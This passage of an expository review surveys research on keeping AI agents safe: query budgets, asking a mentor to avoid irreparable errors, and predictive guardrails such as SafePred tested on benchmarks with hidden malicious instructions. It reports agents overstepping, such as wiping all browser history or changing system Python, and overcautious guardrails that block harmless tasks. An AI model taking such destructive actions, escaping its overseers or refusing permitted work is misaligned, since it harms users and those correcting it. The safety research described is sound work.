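Here $\mathcal{U}(a)$ is the set of worlds in which action $a$ is unsafe, $\mathcal{U}'(a)$ is that set after the probe, $\mu$ is the weight of a set, $c(p)$ is the probe's cost, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose each of the three worlds has a weight of 1/3. The ownership check removes the obstacle to deletion two times in three and otherwise confirms it, so the expected reduction is 2/9. If $c(p) = 1$, the check's score is about 0.22. The controller stops when the best score falls below a threshold, $\eta$, so it would run this check if $\eta$ were 0.1 but not if it were 0.3.

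Unlike the value-of-information formula, this score gives credit for partial progress, such as a probe that removes one of two obstacles to an action. But it ignores how much the action is worth, so the controller may use its last probe to clear the email when the deletion matters far more.

When the controller stops querying without what it needs to act, it should *defer* if new evidence is likely to arrive, *escalate* if it needs someone's approval, and *abstain* if no acceptable action seems possible.

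Akewar and Ranjan prove that if the controller keeps the true world on its list with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the chance of an unsafe commitment is at most $\alpha$. This is because an action that is safe in every world on the list can be unsafe only if the true world isn't on the list. If step 1 fails to propose the true world with probability $\beta$, the bound rises to $\alpha + \beta$.

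The proof assumes that new cases statistically resemble the calibration cases, which may stop being true when tools, rules or attackers change. It also assumes that the rules for which actions are safe in which worlds are correct. Finally, the true world must still be on the list with the stated probability when the controller stops, even though the controller decides when to stop by waiting for an action to pass. The bound covers only one commitment, so an agent that makes many needs a different kind of guarantee.

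Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with three to six worlds per case, three possible actions and probes that always gave true answers. They set $\alpha$ at 5 percent and ran 4,000 test cases for each of ten random seeds. An agent that acted on the best-fitting world made an unsafe commitment in 41.2 percent of cases. One that checked a randomly chosen world before acting on its best guess did so in 4.8 percent. SafeCommit's results depended on how many probes it could use:

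| Probes allowed | Unsafe commitments | Tasks completed | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Even without probes, the safety test kept unsafe commitments low, but only because the agent refused to act more than half the time. A single well-chosen probe made the agent useful again. The small number of probes needed here is weak evidence of how many real agents would need, since they face more possibilities and get less reliable answers.

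In a test where the list left out the true world in about 10 percent of cases, unsafe commitments rose to a worrying 10.1 percent, and the controller still never fell back. No world on its list counted against the action, so it did not use another probe.

### Observed facts and predicted facts

An agent can save queries by predicting some of the answers. In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, Qu (2026) lets the agent do this but keeps its predictions separate from its observations. The agent starts with several candidate plans, each with a list of facts that must be true for it to work. For example, a plan to heat an apple may require the microwave to be empty. For each unsettled fact, a predictor gives a probability that it is true and a separate estimate of its own uncertainty.

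If the probability is close to one half or the uncertainty is high, the agent makes an observation, which uses one query. Otherwise it provisionally accepts the prediction and drops the plans that conflict with it. Each new prediction draws only on observed facts, so one wrong guess can't become evidence for the next. Before the agent commits to a plan, a verifier checks that every fact the plan needs is either observed or follows logically from observations. If the plan doesn't pass, the procedure returns a failure, and the agent can plan again.

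Predictions therefore save queries mainly by ruling plans out. Once the agent accepts a prediction, it removes the predicted fact from its list of things to look up. If the remaining plan depends on that fact and no observation implies it, the verifier will reject the plan even if the agent still has queries left.

Looking can also change the environment, since an agent has to open a cupboard to see inside. Qu's verifier checks that a plan will work, but not whether anyone will mind its side effects.

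Qu reports a success rate of 98.7 percent on 134 simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark. The best earlier system reached 98.3 percent, and the difference is too small to show which is better. Removing parts of the method was more informative. Without the verifier, the failure rate rose from 2 to 9 percent and the average number of planning rounds from 3 to 6. Without the rule for choosing between looking and predicting, the failure rate was 4 percent. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, the method scored 58.62 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.75 for the best alternative.

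Qu didn't add a count of queries to the usual benchmark measures, so these results don't show how many the agent saved. The success rate on household tasks began at 88 percent and reached about 98 only after three or four rounds in which the system learned from its failures. Such failures are acceptable when the agent is handling apples, but an agent that deletes files may not be able to try again.

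### Choosing the form of the question

People can answer a query in several ways, some of which take more effort than others. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose which situations to ask about and what form the answer should take. A person can approve or reject an action, pick the safer of two actions, demonstrate a safe one, or watch the robot and correct it. They can also say how serious a mistake is. In one test, the robot learned from where people looked.

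The robot groups similar situations and asks about at least one from each group. It then asks more about the groups where recent answers contradicted its expectations. It chooses a response format based on how likely the person is to respond in that format, how much effort this takes, and what it has learned from the format so far. Formats that it has rarely received get a bonus, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. It keeps asking until its budget runs out, and formats that demand more effort use up more of the budget.

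The robot generalizes from these answers to situations it hasn't asked about. If someone objects to its driving over wet grass in one place, it expects the same objection elsewhere. The robot therefore learns much more from a few queries than it would with Zhang and colleagues' method, where each answer settles exactly one feature, but it loses that method's guarantee that it will change only what the user has explicitly allowed.

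In four simulated environments, the method caused about the same amount of harm as the alternatives, or less. Corrections taught the robot quickly, but they require someone to watch it constantly. The robot did better in a box-pushing task when demonstrations came before corrections, but in a task with breakable vases it did better when corrections came first.

Avoiding harm also made journeys longer. In the navigation task, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49.2 for a robot trained this way, 36.1 for one that ignored side effects, and 51.4 for one with full knowledge of them. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated the human answers and assumed they were immediate and accurate, so the best format could be different with real people who answer late or carelessly.

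An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that is missing one piece of information and can either search for it or pay a fee to ask a person. The best strategy sets one limit on failed searches before asking and another after asking. If the fee is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

### When the budget runs out

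Language-model agents don't necessarily adjust to their budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 questions that it could answer properly only by paying for a deeper search. The smallest of three budgets couldn't cover that search, and the model bought it in only 1 of 115 cases with the middle budget and 3 of 115 with the largest. On easier questions where cheap evidence was enough, a Gemini model with its largest budget bought unnecessary deep searches 19.4 percent of the time. An agent can therefore use up its budget without asking the question that mattered, or stop long before the budget runs out.

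Running out of queries gives the agent no evidence that its candidate action is safe. It should decide using what it has already learned. The agent should publish the unredacted report if it has permission and can take the page down before anyone reads it. If the exposure would be irreversible, it should send the report only to its owner. If it has no safe fallback, it should stop and say which question remains open, so that someone can answer it later.

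An agent that runs out of questions also can't assume it has permission to act. In one of its test settings, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits only optional questions. The agent must still get any confirmation that the rules require before a consequential action, and these confirmations don't count against the limit, so an agent that has used all its questions on fonts and headings can still ask before it publishes. The person's attention remains limited, though, and if nobody is there to confirm, the agent has to wait.

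Falling back can do harm if the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose it deletes last year's page, runs out of queries and decides not to publish the new report, leaving readers with neither. Before it takes the first step, while it still has queries left, the agent should therefore make sure it has a safe place to stop.

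## Can an agent ask rarely and still avoid catastrophe?

An agent that runs for years has a harder problem than one with a query budget for a single task. It will keep meeting new situations, but nobody wants to answer its questions at the same rate forever. Ideally, it would ask often at first and then less and less, without ever making an irreparable mistake. Learning theorists have found some conditions that make this possible. In their models, the agent can ask a *mentor*, a trusted party, what the mentor would do in the current state. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' robot, the agent doesn't start with a correct model of its environment.

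### Why trial and error fails

Suppose every step carries a 0.1 percent chance of *catastrophe*, meaning harm that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps is then

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

For a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, the risk per step has to be about 0.001 percent, which is a hundred times smaller. Over 10,000 steps, it has to be ten times smaller again. Any fixed, nonzero error rate eventually becomes too high if the agent keeps running.

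Learning algorithms are usually designed for a weaker goal. Theorists judge them by *regret*, the gap between what the agent achieves and what a reference *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) would have achieved. The usual goal is for the average regret per step to go to zero. An agent can reach that goal after many early blunders if it does well enough afterwards, so most algorithms in effect try everything and keep what works.

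This approach depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most exploration methods assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. If that is true, the agent can safely favour states it has rarely visited. The assumption fails for a robot helicopter that crashes while exploring, because it can't fly back to where it started.

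Moldovan and Abbeel's own method uses no mentor. The agent explores only in ways that let it return home with a chosen probability. It must be able to find the way back, not just know that one exists. In one of their examples, the agent can enter a state from which exactly one of two routes leads home, but it doesn't know which. Deciding whether a sufficiently safe plan exists is computationally intractable in general, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Without outside help, the agent also needs beliefs that let it learn about a state before visiting it, much as a novice pilot learns about flying from very low hops. Otherwise, it can't tell whether an untried action is very good or fatal.

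### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the danger into the agent's objective. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving all $T$ steps. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

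$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, because an agent with a small average regret per step could still be almost certain to fail.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so its only feedback is the mentor's action when it asks. Similarly, in real life, people can see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. A driver who gets home safely doesn't learn whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten.

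To learn anything from these answers about situations it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some connection between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The right-hand side is a constant $L$ times the distance between the situations $x$ and $x'$. If the mentor has told the agent what to do in $x'$, doing the same in $x$ adds at most this much risk.

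### Why a few questions may not be enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that rarely asks cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. If the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would certainly avoid one. This holds even when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

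The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Learning the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent in the others, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. Local generalization limits the damage from each wrong guess, since the sections are narrow and both actions are safe at the edges of each section. But the agent makes so many wrong guesses that the small risks add up.

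For example, suppose $L$ is 1 and the agent takes a million steps, with 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. The agent's chance of surviving is still only about 1 in 77,000.

### When the questions can become rare

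The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues' second result requires the policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were final. Either of two conditions will do:

- The class has finite *VC dimension*, and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. For policies of the form "publish if the risk score is below some cut-off", it is 1, because no such policy publishes the riskier of two reports and holds back the safer one.
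- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner. This condition allows any sequence of inputs, but it rules out even the simple cut-off policies when scores can take any value between 0 and 1.

Under either condition, regret and the rate of asking can both go to zero as $T$ grows. The algorithm combines two methods:

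1. The agent gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. It asks at random on a small share of steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. On other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and sees which action that policy proposes.
2. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks again and does what the mentor would do.

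The first method limits the number of wrong choices, and the second limits the risk from each. Asking only in unfamiliar situations wouldn't be enough. If the mentor has answered many nearby cases but never with the proposed action, those cases are no reason to think the action is safe.

With one-dimensional inputs and $L=1$, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bounds scale like this:

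| Steps | Wrong choices | Most risk added by each | Total added risk | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

These figures show how the bounds change with $T$, and the numbers for a real system could be much larger. An agent that will run longer needs a stricter standard for what counts as similar, because it has more chances to fail. It asks more questions in total but on a smaller share of its steps.

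### When actions change what comes next

In this model, regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. It therefore leaves out an important kind of mistake, in which an action does no immediate harm but leads to a much worse situation than the mentor would have reached.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to cover such mistakes. In its example, one action leads to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. Some earlier definitions of regret compare policies only from the agent's current state onwards. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no regret, because every action there is equally bad. The paper instead has the mentor and the agent start from the same state and follow separate paths. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to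 Hell, the agent loses almost the maximum possible reward.

The extension also gives the agent a goal besides survival. It has to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, in an environment that may have infinitely many states and never resets. The proof divides the reward it loses into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. If the total added risk of catastrophe is at most $R$ for every way of assigning the risks that satisfies local generalization, then the lost reward is at most

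$$(T+1)\,R$$

The factor of $T+1$ is there because an early mistake can reduce the reward on every later step. Since $R$ goes to zero, the average loss per step does too. The same algorithm works, but local generalization must now apply to where actions lead, meaning that taking the mentor's action from a similar state must give nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

Asking becomes rare very slowly when many features of a situation matter. For states described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the share of steps with a query shrinks roughly as

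$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

Again ignoring constants, the share falls to 1 percent after 100 million steps with one number and after $10^{44}$ steps with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent data before it starts could help considerably, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. The method also requires the agent to observe the state fully and measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built such a detector, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

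### The pessimistic agent

An agent can also decide when to ask by predicting what will happen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that keeps many world models and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

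Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step, the agent decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It calculates $Y$, the reward it can expect from its own best policy in the worst of the selected models.
2. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates $X$, the reward the mentor would get if both were correct.
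3. It lets the mentor choose the action if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y$ is zero.

The agent therefore asks when the mentor might do much better than it would, or when every policy has a plausible model in which it earns nothing. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero.

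They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any event $E$ of a suitable kind. The designers don't have to know what $E$ is, but a program must be able to detect it within certain limits on time and memory. The proof imagines a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has never happened, no observation can count against this model any more than against the true one. If the agent includes it among the plausible models, any action that causes $E$ looks worthless. The agent will choose something else or, if every option looks worthless, ask the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

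$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and $c_E$ is the imagined model's initial probability divided by the true model's. If these are 0.1 and 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.999 percent. An agent that is "95 percent pessimistic" would get no useful guarantee.

The pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But it can't outperform the mentor by causing a good but unprecedented event, because it avoids all unprecedented events.

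Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and their results don't show how quickly it stops asking. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the rule and adds rates. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a very bad reward, $-L$, is also possible ($L$ here isn't the constant in local generalization). After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to $-1$ or below. With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2 percent chance of the worst reward forever is enough to trigger the handover.

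The agent also hands over to its mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn from what they do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on a shrinking share of steps. The expected number of safety handovers is finite but can be large. If $L$ is 1,000, the true model starts with a probability of 0.001, and the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, the bound on that number is roughly 690,000. To guard against events that take longer to describe, $L$ has to double with each extra bit in the description. The exact agent is impossible to compute, so its guarantees don't automatically carry over to a language model told to be cautious.

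### What a mentor's answer leaves out

A mentor tells the agent what they would do in its situation. This isn't a forecast, and it needn't explain what the agent's candidate action would cause. Suppose the agent with the aggregate report asks its owner, who replies, "I'd send it only to me." The agent can now act safely, but it doesn't know whether the problem was the names in the appendix, an embargo or the choice of website. It doesn't even know that publishing would do harm, since the owner may just prefer to read reports first.

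When the next report has no names in it, the agent can judge only whether that report is similar enough to the last one. It would have known which difference matters if it had received a forecast that publishing would expose forty people. But Ebtekar and Cohen don't require the mentor to understand every danger, only to know a safe action, and the owner can choose one without knowing how the publishing tool handles attachments.

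Even when an agent uses forecasts, small risks accumulate over many actions. In the earlier example, with a predictor that had 80 percent recall, each report still had a 2 percent chance of exposing someone. Over fifty independent reports, the chance of exposing someone at least once is about 64 percent. An agent that acts often needs a predictor that rarely misses harm, or a safe fallback for most of its actions.

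The rule of asking in unfamiliar situations carries over less well to a predictor. It works in these models because the mentor is reliable in the situations that are unfamiliar to the agent. A predictor may share the agent's blind spots, so asking it about the hardest cases could mean relying on its worst forecasts. Cohen and Hutter's pessimism is easier to adapt, because an agent can compare several forecasts and plan for the worst plausible one, or use a cautious bound on the probability of harm.

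### When the mentor is wrong, late or out of their depth

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer almost no protection if the mentor is dangerous. If the mentor's policy has a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per step, an agent that matches it perfectly has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent may also apply a single bad answer to similar situations without asking again.

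A mentor who is safe but unambitious is less of a problem. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy showing that the agent eventually earns the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

If the mentor causes an event even once by mistake, Cohen and Hutter's agent can lose its protection against causing it too, because the event is no longer unprecedented. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can stay protected after more mistakes, because a larger $L$ increases the number of times the mentors must have caused the event before the agent might cause it.

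An agent could also learn when to overrule its expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) analyses an agent that is penalised for asking an expert and learns to correct the expert's answers. Its regret bound has separate terms for judging the risk without an answer, judging it with one, and learning how to respond. But the bound grows with the number of steps, so it can't guarantee that the total chance of an irreparable mistake stays small.

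Another assumption is that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, and a slow mentor may not. An agent holding a report can wait for its owner, but a surgical robot may do harm by stopping halfway through an operation. If waiting is safe, the agent may not need a mentor for every unfamiliar case. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking. The agent can learn while trying to avoid irreparable errors if its inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution. It can't if every input is far from anything familiar, because it then has no safe way to find out which actions would help.

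The hardest case is a mentor who doesn't know what to do. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never follow it themselves. That is a reason to ask what the mentor would do instead of asking them to approve the agent's plan. But asking this helps only if the mentor can still act safely from the state the agent has reached. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor who takes over has to deal with the results of everything the agent has already done. The mentor may never have been in such a state, because their own choices would not have led there. If the agent has already built a successor without the same restrictions, the mentor may be unable to stop it even after shutting down the original.

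## How are the consequences of an action predicted?

A predictor has to work out what the agent's proposed action would do, whereas a mentor only has to know a safe action. Designers use four main methods, which differ in what information the predictor receives and what errors it tends to make.

| Method | Input | Output | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the action in a copy of the environment | A copy of the current state, and the action itself | The state that results | The copy differs from the original |
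| Prompt a language model | A description of the state, the action, the task and the rules | A written forecast, often with the rules it would break | A plausible forecast that is wrong, or alarm at a harmless action |
| Learn a forward model | The values of the variables that describe the state, and the action | Predicted values for the next few steps | Small errors that grow with each step, and mistakes about unfamiliar actions |
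| Distil forecasts into a verdict | The agent's internal summary of its situation, and the action | A yes or no, sometimes with a short description | Blindness to whatever the summary leaves out |

### Guardrails that don't forecast

Many guardrails, the systems that check an agent's actions, are *reactive*. They judge a proposed action from the current situation, without using any of these methods to predict its consequences. A *predictive* guardrail first predicts the action's consequences and then judges that prediction.

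*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is setting up a Python project and finds that the computer has the wrong version of Python. The agent proposes to change the version for the whole machine. A reactive guardrail would probably allow this, because it fixes the immediate problem. But other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

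*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested reactive guardrails. Each guardrail received the user's instruction, the current screen and one candidate action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best one, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9 percent of 324 actions correctly and made no mistakes on steps from ordinary tasks. On actions from tasks with an added hazard, no guardrail scored above 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale that weights the three labels equally.

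An agent then carried out 45 tasks with such hazards. In one, the user asks it to clear their YouTube history. Deleting all the browser's history would complete the task but also destroy entries the agent should keep. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, it again finished 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and the guardrail stopped 2. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have been safe.

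This is a poor result for checking one step at a time, but it doesn't show that forecasts would have helped. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan didn't test a predictive guardrail on these tasks, and some of the hazards, like the extra history entries, were already in the present state.

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the forecast. They train one model to summarize how the rest of the run is likely to go, then judge whether the run is safe in light of that summary. Across three benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in 7.2 percent of cases on average. The rate was 12.3 percent when the same model judged without writing a forecast, and 14.9 percent with a model that had never learned to forecast. Part of the increase to 12.3 percent may come from using the model in a way it wasn't trained for, but that can't explain the increase to 14.9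 percent.

The forecasts also reduced false alarms. On the only benchmark that measured performance on harmless tasks, the agent completed 68 percent of them when the guardrail used forecasts and 56 percent when it did not.

Xiong and colleagues also gave the model a true summary of what happened next. Unsafe outcomes fell only to 5.2 percent because the model still misjudged outcomes it had been told about. Even a perfect forecast would not prevent most of the remaining failures, so in training they rewarded forecasts both for matching what happened and for leading to the right verdict. Rewarding only the match doubled the rate of unsafe outcomes.

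### Running the action in a copy

The most direct way to find out what an action does is to try it where it can do no harm. The agent with the aggregate report could publish it to a private copy of the website and open the page as a visitor would. The agent would find the forty names in the appendix even if nobody had thought about attachments, because the real publishing software handles the file. Running real software also avoids relying on a predictor that may have an incentive to slant its answer.

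Testing an action on a copy of the real environment predicts its consequences only as accurately as the copy matches the original. A test site may hold last month's data or have different permissions. If it has no subscribers, the test won't show that publishing automatically emails every subscriber. A copy that is too faithful can change the real environment during the test. For example, if someone forgot to disconnect the mail server, the test itself sends the email.

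A planner can mispredict the consequences of an action even when it has the exact rules of its environment. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tests planners in artificial environments where the true effect of every action is known. One planner was given the exact equations that govern these environments. It still chose actions that broke a safety condition 3.7 to 16 percent of the time, depending on the environment, because its information about the starting state was slightly inaccurate and it couldn't predict the random events that followed. A planner that assumed its actions would change nothing broke the condition 27 to 39 percent of the time.

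### Prompting a language model

Few agents have a good copy of everything they can affect. A language model needs only a description, and it has read a great deal about what happens when people delete folders or change settings. Chen and colleagues' system, SafePred, uses one as a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of rules and merges duplicates. The system adds a general rule against actions that drift away from the task's goal.
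2. The agent proposes a candidate action. The predictor receives it with a text version of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's current plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. The predictor writes two forecasts. The short-term one describes the next screen. The long-term one describes what the action does to the rest of the task, such as moving it forward or creating an obstacle that the agent can't remove.
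4. It lists the rules that these outcomes would break and explains why. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent may commit. Otherwise, the agent receives the explanation, rewrites its plan for the whole task and proposes another action.

In the Python case, the short-term forecast would be that the version number changes and the project runs. The long-term forecast should include the other programs that stop working. An agent that revises only the step might try a slightly different version of Python, which would do the same damage. It could instead revise the plan and create a separate Python installation for the project, leaving the rest of the machine alone.

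The rules in step 4 are needed because a model can predict a state correctly without recognizing that it is harmful. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found this with phone agents. Other researchers had trained a model to predict the next screen, and after that training it was slightly better at doing so but worse at telling risky runs from safe ones.

Chen and colleagues use a single summary for the long-term forecast instead of predicting one screen after another, because errors build up from one prediction to the next and an attacker or a change in the environment can intervene at any point. However, a summary has no intermediate states to check against what actually happens.

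### What SafePred's results show

Chen and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks from OS-Harm cover both hidden malicious instructions and the agent's own mistakes in desktop programs. WASP hides malicious instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages. They report three measures for whole tasks:

- *Policy compliance rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the safety rules, as judged by a language model.
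- *Success rate* is the share of tasks that the agent completed, whether or not it kept to the rules. A language model judged this on OS-Harm, and fixed checks did so on WASP.
- *Success under policy* is the share of tasks in which the agent did both.

| Benchmark | Guardrail | Policy compliance | Success | Success under policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 23.0% |
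| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 92.9% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but its largest gains came on WASP, where Chen and colleagues count every attack as a short-term risk. The evidence for predicting distant consequences comes from the 44 OS-Harm tasks that they classify as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent complied with policy in 41 of these tasks (93.2 percent) without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, an improvement of three tasks. It also complied in all 44 when given a short safety prompt, but then completed only one of them.

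Chen and colleagues report a 35.0 percent success rate on these tasks, the same as their figure for OS-Harm as a whole. But subtracting their short-term results from the total leaves 11 successes in 44 tasks, or 25 percent, which is only one more success than the agent achieved without a guardrail.

They also report accuracy, which is the share of single actions that the guardrail labelled correctly, and the false alarm rate for single actions. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred had an accuracy of 90.6 percent and a false alarm rate of 4.5 percent, compared with 89.5 and 5.2 percent for HarmonyGuard. Another reactive guardrail had a lower false alarm rate than either, at 2.5 percent. Because SafePred and HarmonyGuard differ so little in detection, much of SafePred's advantage on whole tasks probably comes from telling the agent what to do instead. Zhao and colleagues found that giving forecasts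 more influence doesn't steadily improve safety, so these gains may not carry over to other agents.

The quality of the language model also affects the predictions. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for serious risk. They trained a small model on about 1,500 forecasts from stronger models. Using this small model, the agent complied in 94 percent of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23 percent. Since the training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, these results are weak evidence of how the small model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

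### Other places to put the forecast

Yu and colleagues' SeerGuard first rejects openly harmful requests. For the rest, it predicts in words what the next phone screen will show before each action, and refuses to continue if the predicted result looks unsafe. Its model answered 76.2 percent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, while people answered 83.2 percent correctly. On a set of recorded runs, it flagged 79 percent of the harmful ones but, judging by its precision, also about 40 percent of the harmless ones.

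*SafeMCP* (2026) predicts consequences before the agent chooses an action. It removes tools that would inevitably lead to an unsafe state, and the agent chooses from the rest. For example, an agent with an unredacted report would have no publishing tool to call, rather than having its proposal to publish refused.

*DreamGuard* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to look ahead with a language model before every action. It uses a *latent* world model, which predicts consequences in a compressed numerical form instead of sentences.

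### Learning how the environment responds

A forward model learns from records of past states, actions and results. Its predictions from these records can be wrong if it treats setting a variable the same as observing it.

Consider a server whose fan speeds up when the server gets hot. In the records, a fast fan usually goes with a high temperature. Someone who sees that the fan is running fast should therefore expect the server to be hot. But if an agent sets the fan to fast, the server gets cooler. In the usual notation,

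$$P(\text{hot}\mid \text{fan fast}) \;\ne\; P(\text{hot}\mid do(\text{fan fast}))$$

where $do$ marks a value that someone has set from outside. A model that ignores the difference would advise an agent to cool the server by slowing the fan.

Madapathi's model avoids this by learning a separate rule for each variable:

$$z^i_{t+1}=\begin{cases} v & \text{if the action sets variable } i \text{ to } v\\[2pt] f_i(\text{the causes of } i \text{ at time } t)+\epsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

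Here $z^i$ is the value of variable $i$, $f_i$ is its learned rule and $\epsilon$ is random noise. When the agent sets the fan speed, the model suspends the rule that heat speeds up the fan but keeps the rule that the fan cools the server.

An ordinary model can also learn the right answer if its input includes the agent's action and the full state, and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. According to Madapathi, separately learned rules should help most when the agent has little data or considers a new combination of actions, because the model can combine them.

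The planner uses the model as follows:

1. For each candidate action, it predicts the next state, then predicts two more steps on the assumption that the agent does nothing else.
2. It discards every candidate whose predicted states break the safety condition at any of the three steps.
3. If no candidate is left, it defers, meaning that it takes no action.
4. Otherwise, it picks the candidate that does best on the goal.

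Suppose a server must stay below 80 degrees, and the model predicts that slowing the fan would bring it to 62, 71 and then 83 degrees over the next three steps. The planner rejects the action because the third temperature exceeds the limit. A planner that checked only the first step would have allowed it.

### What the learned models got right

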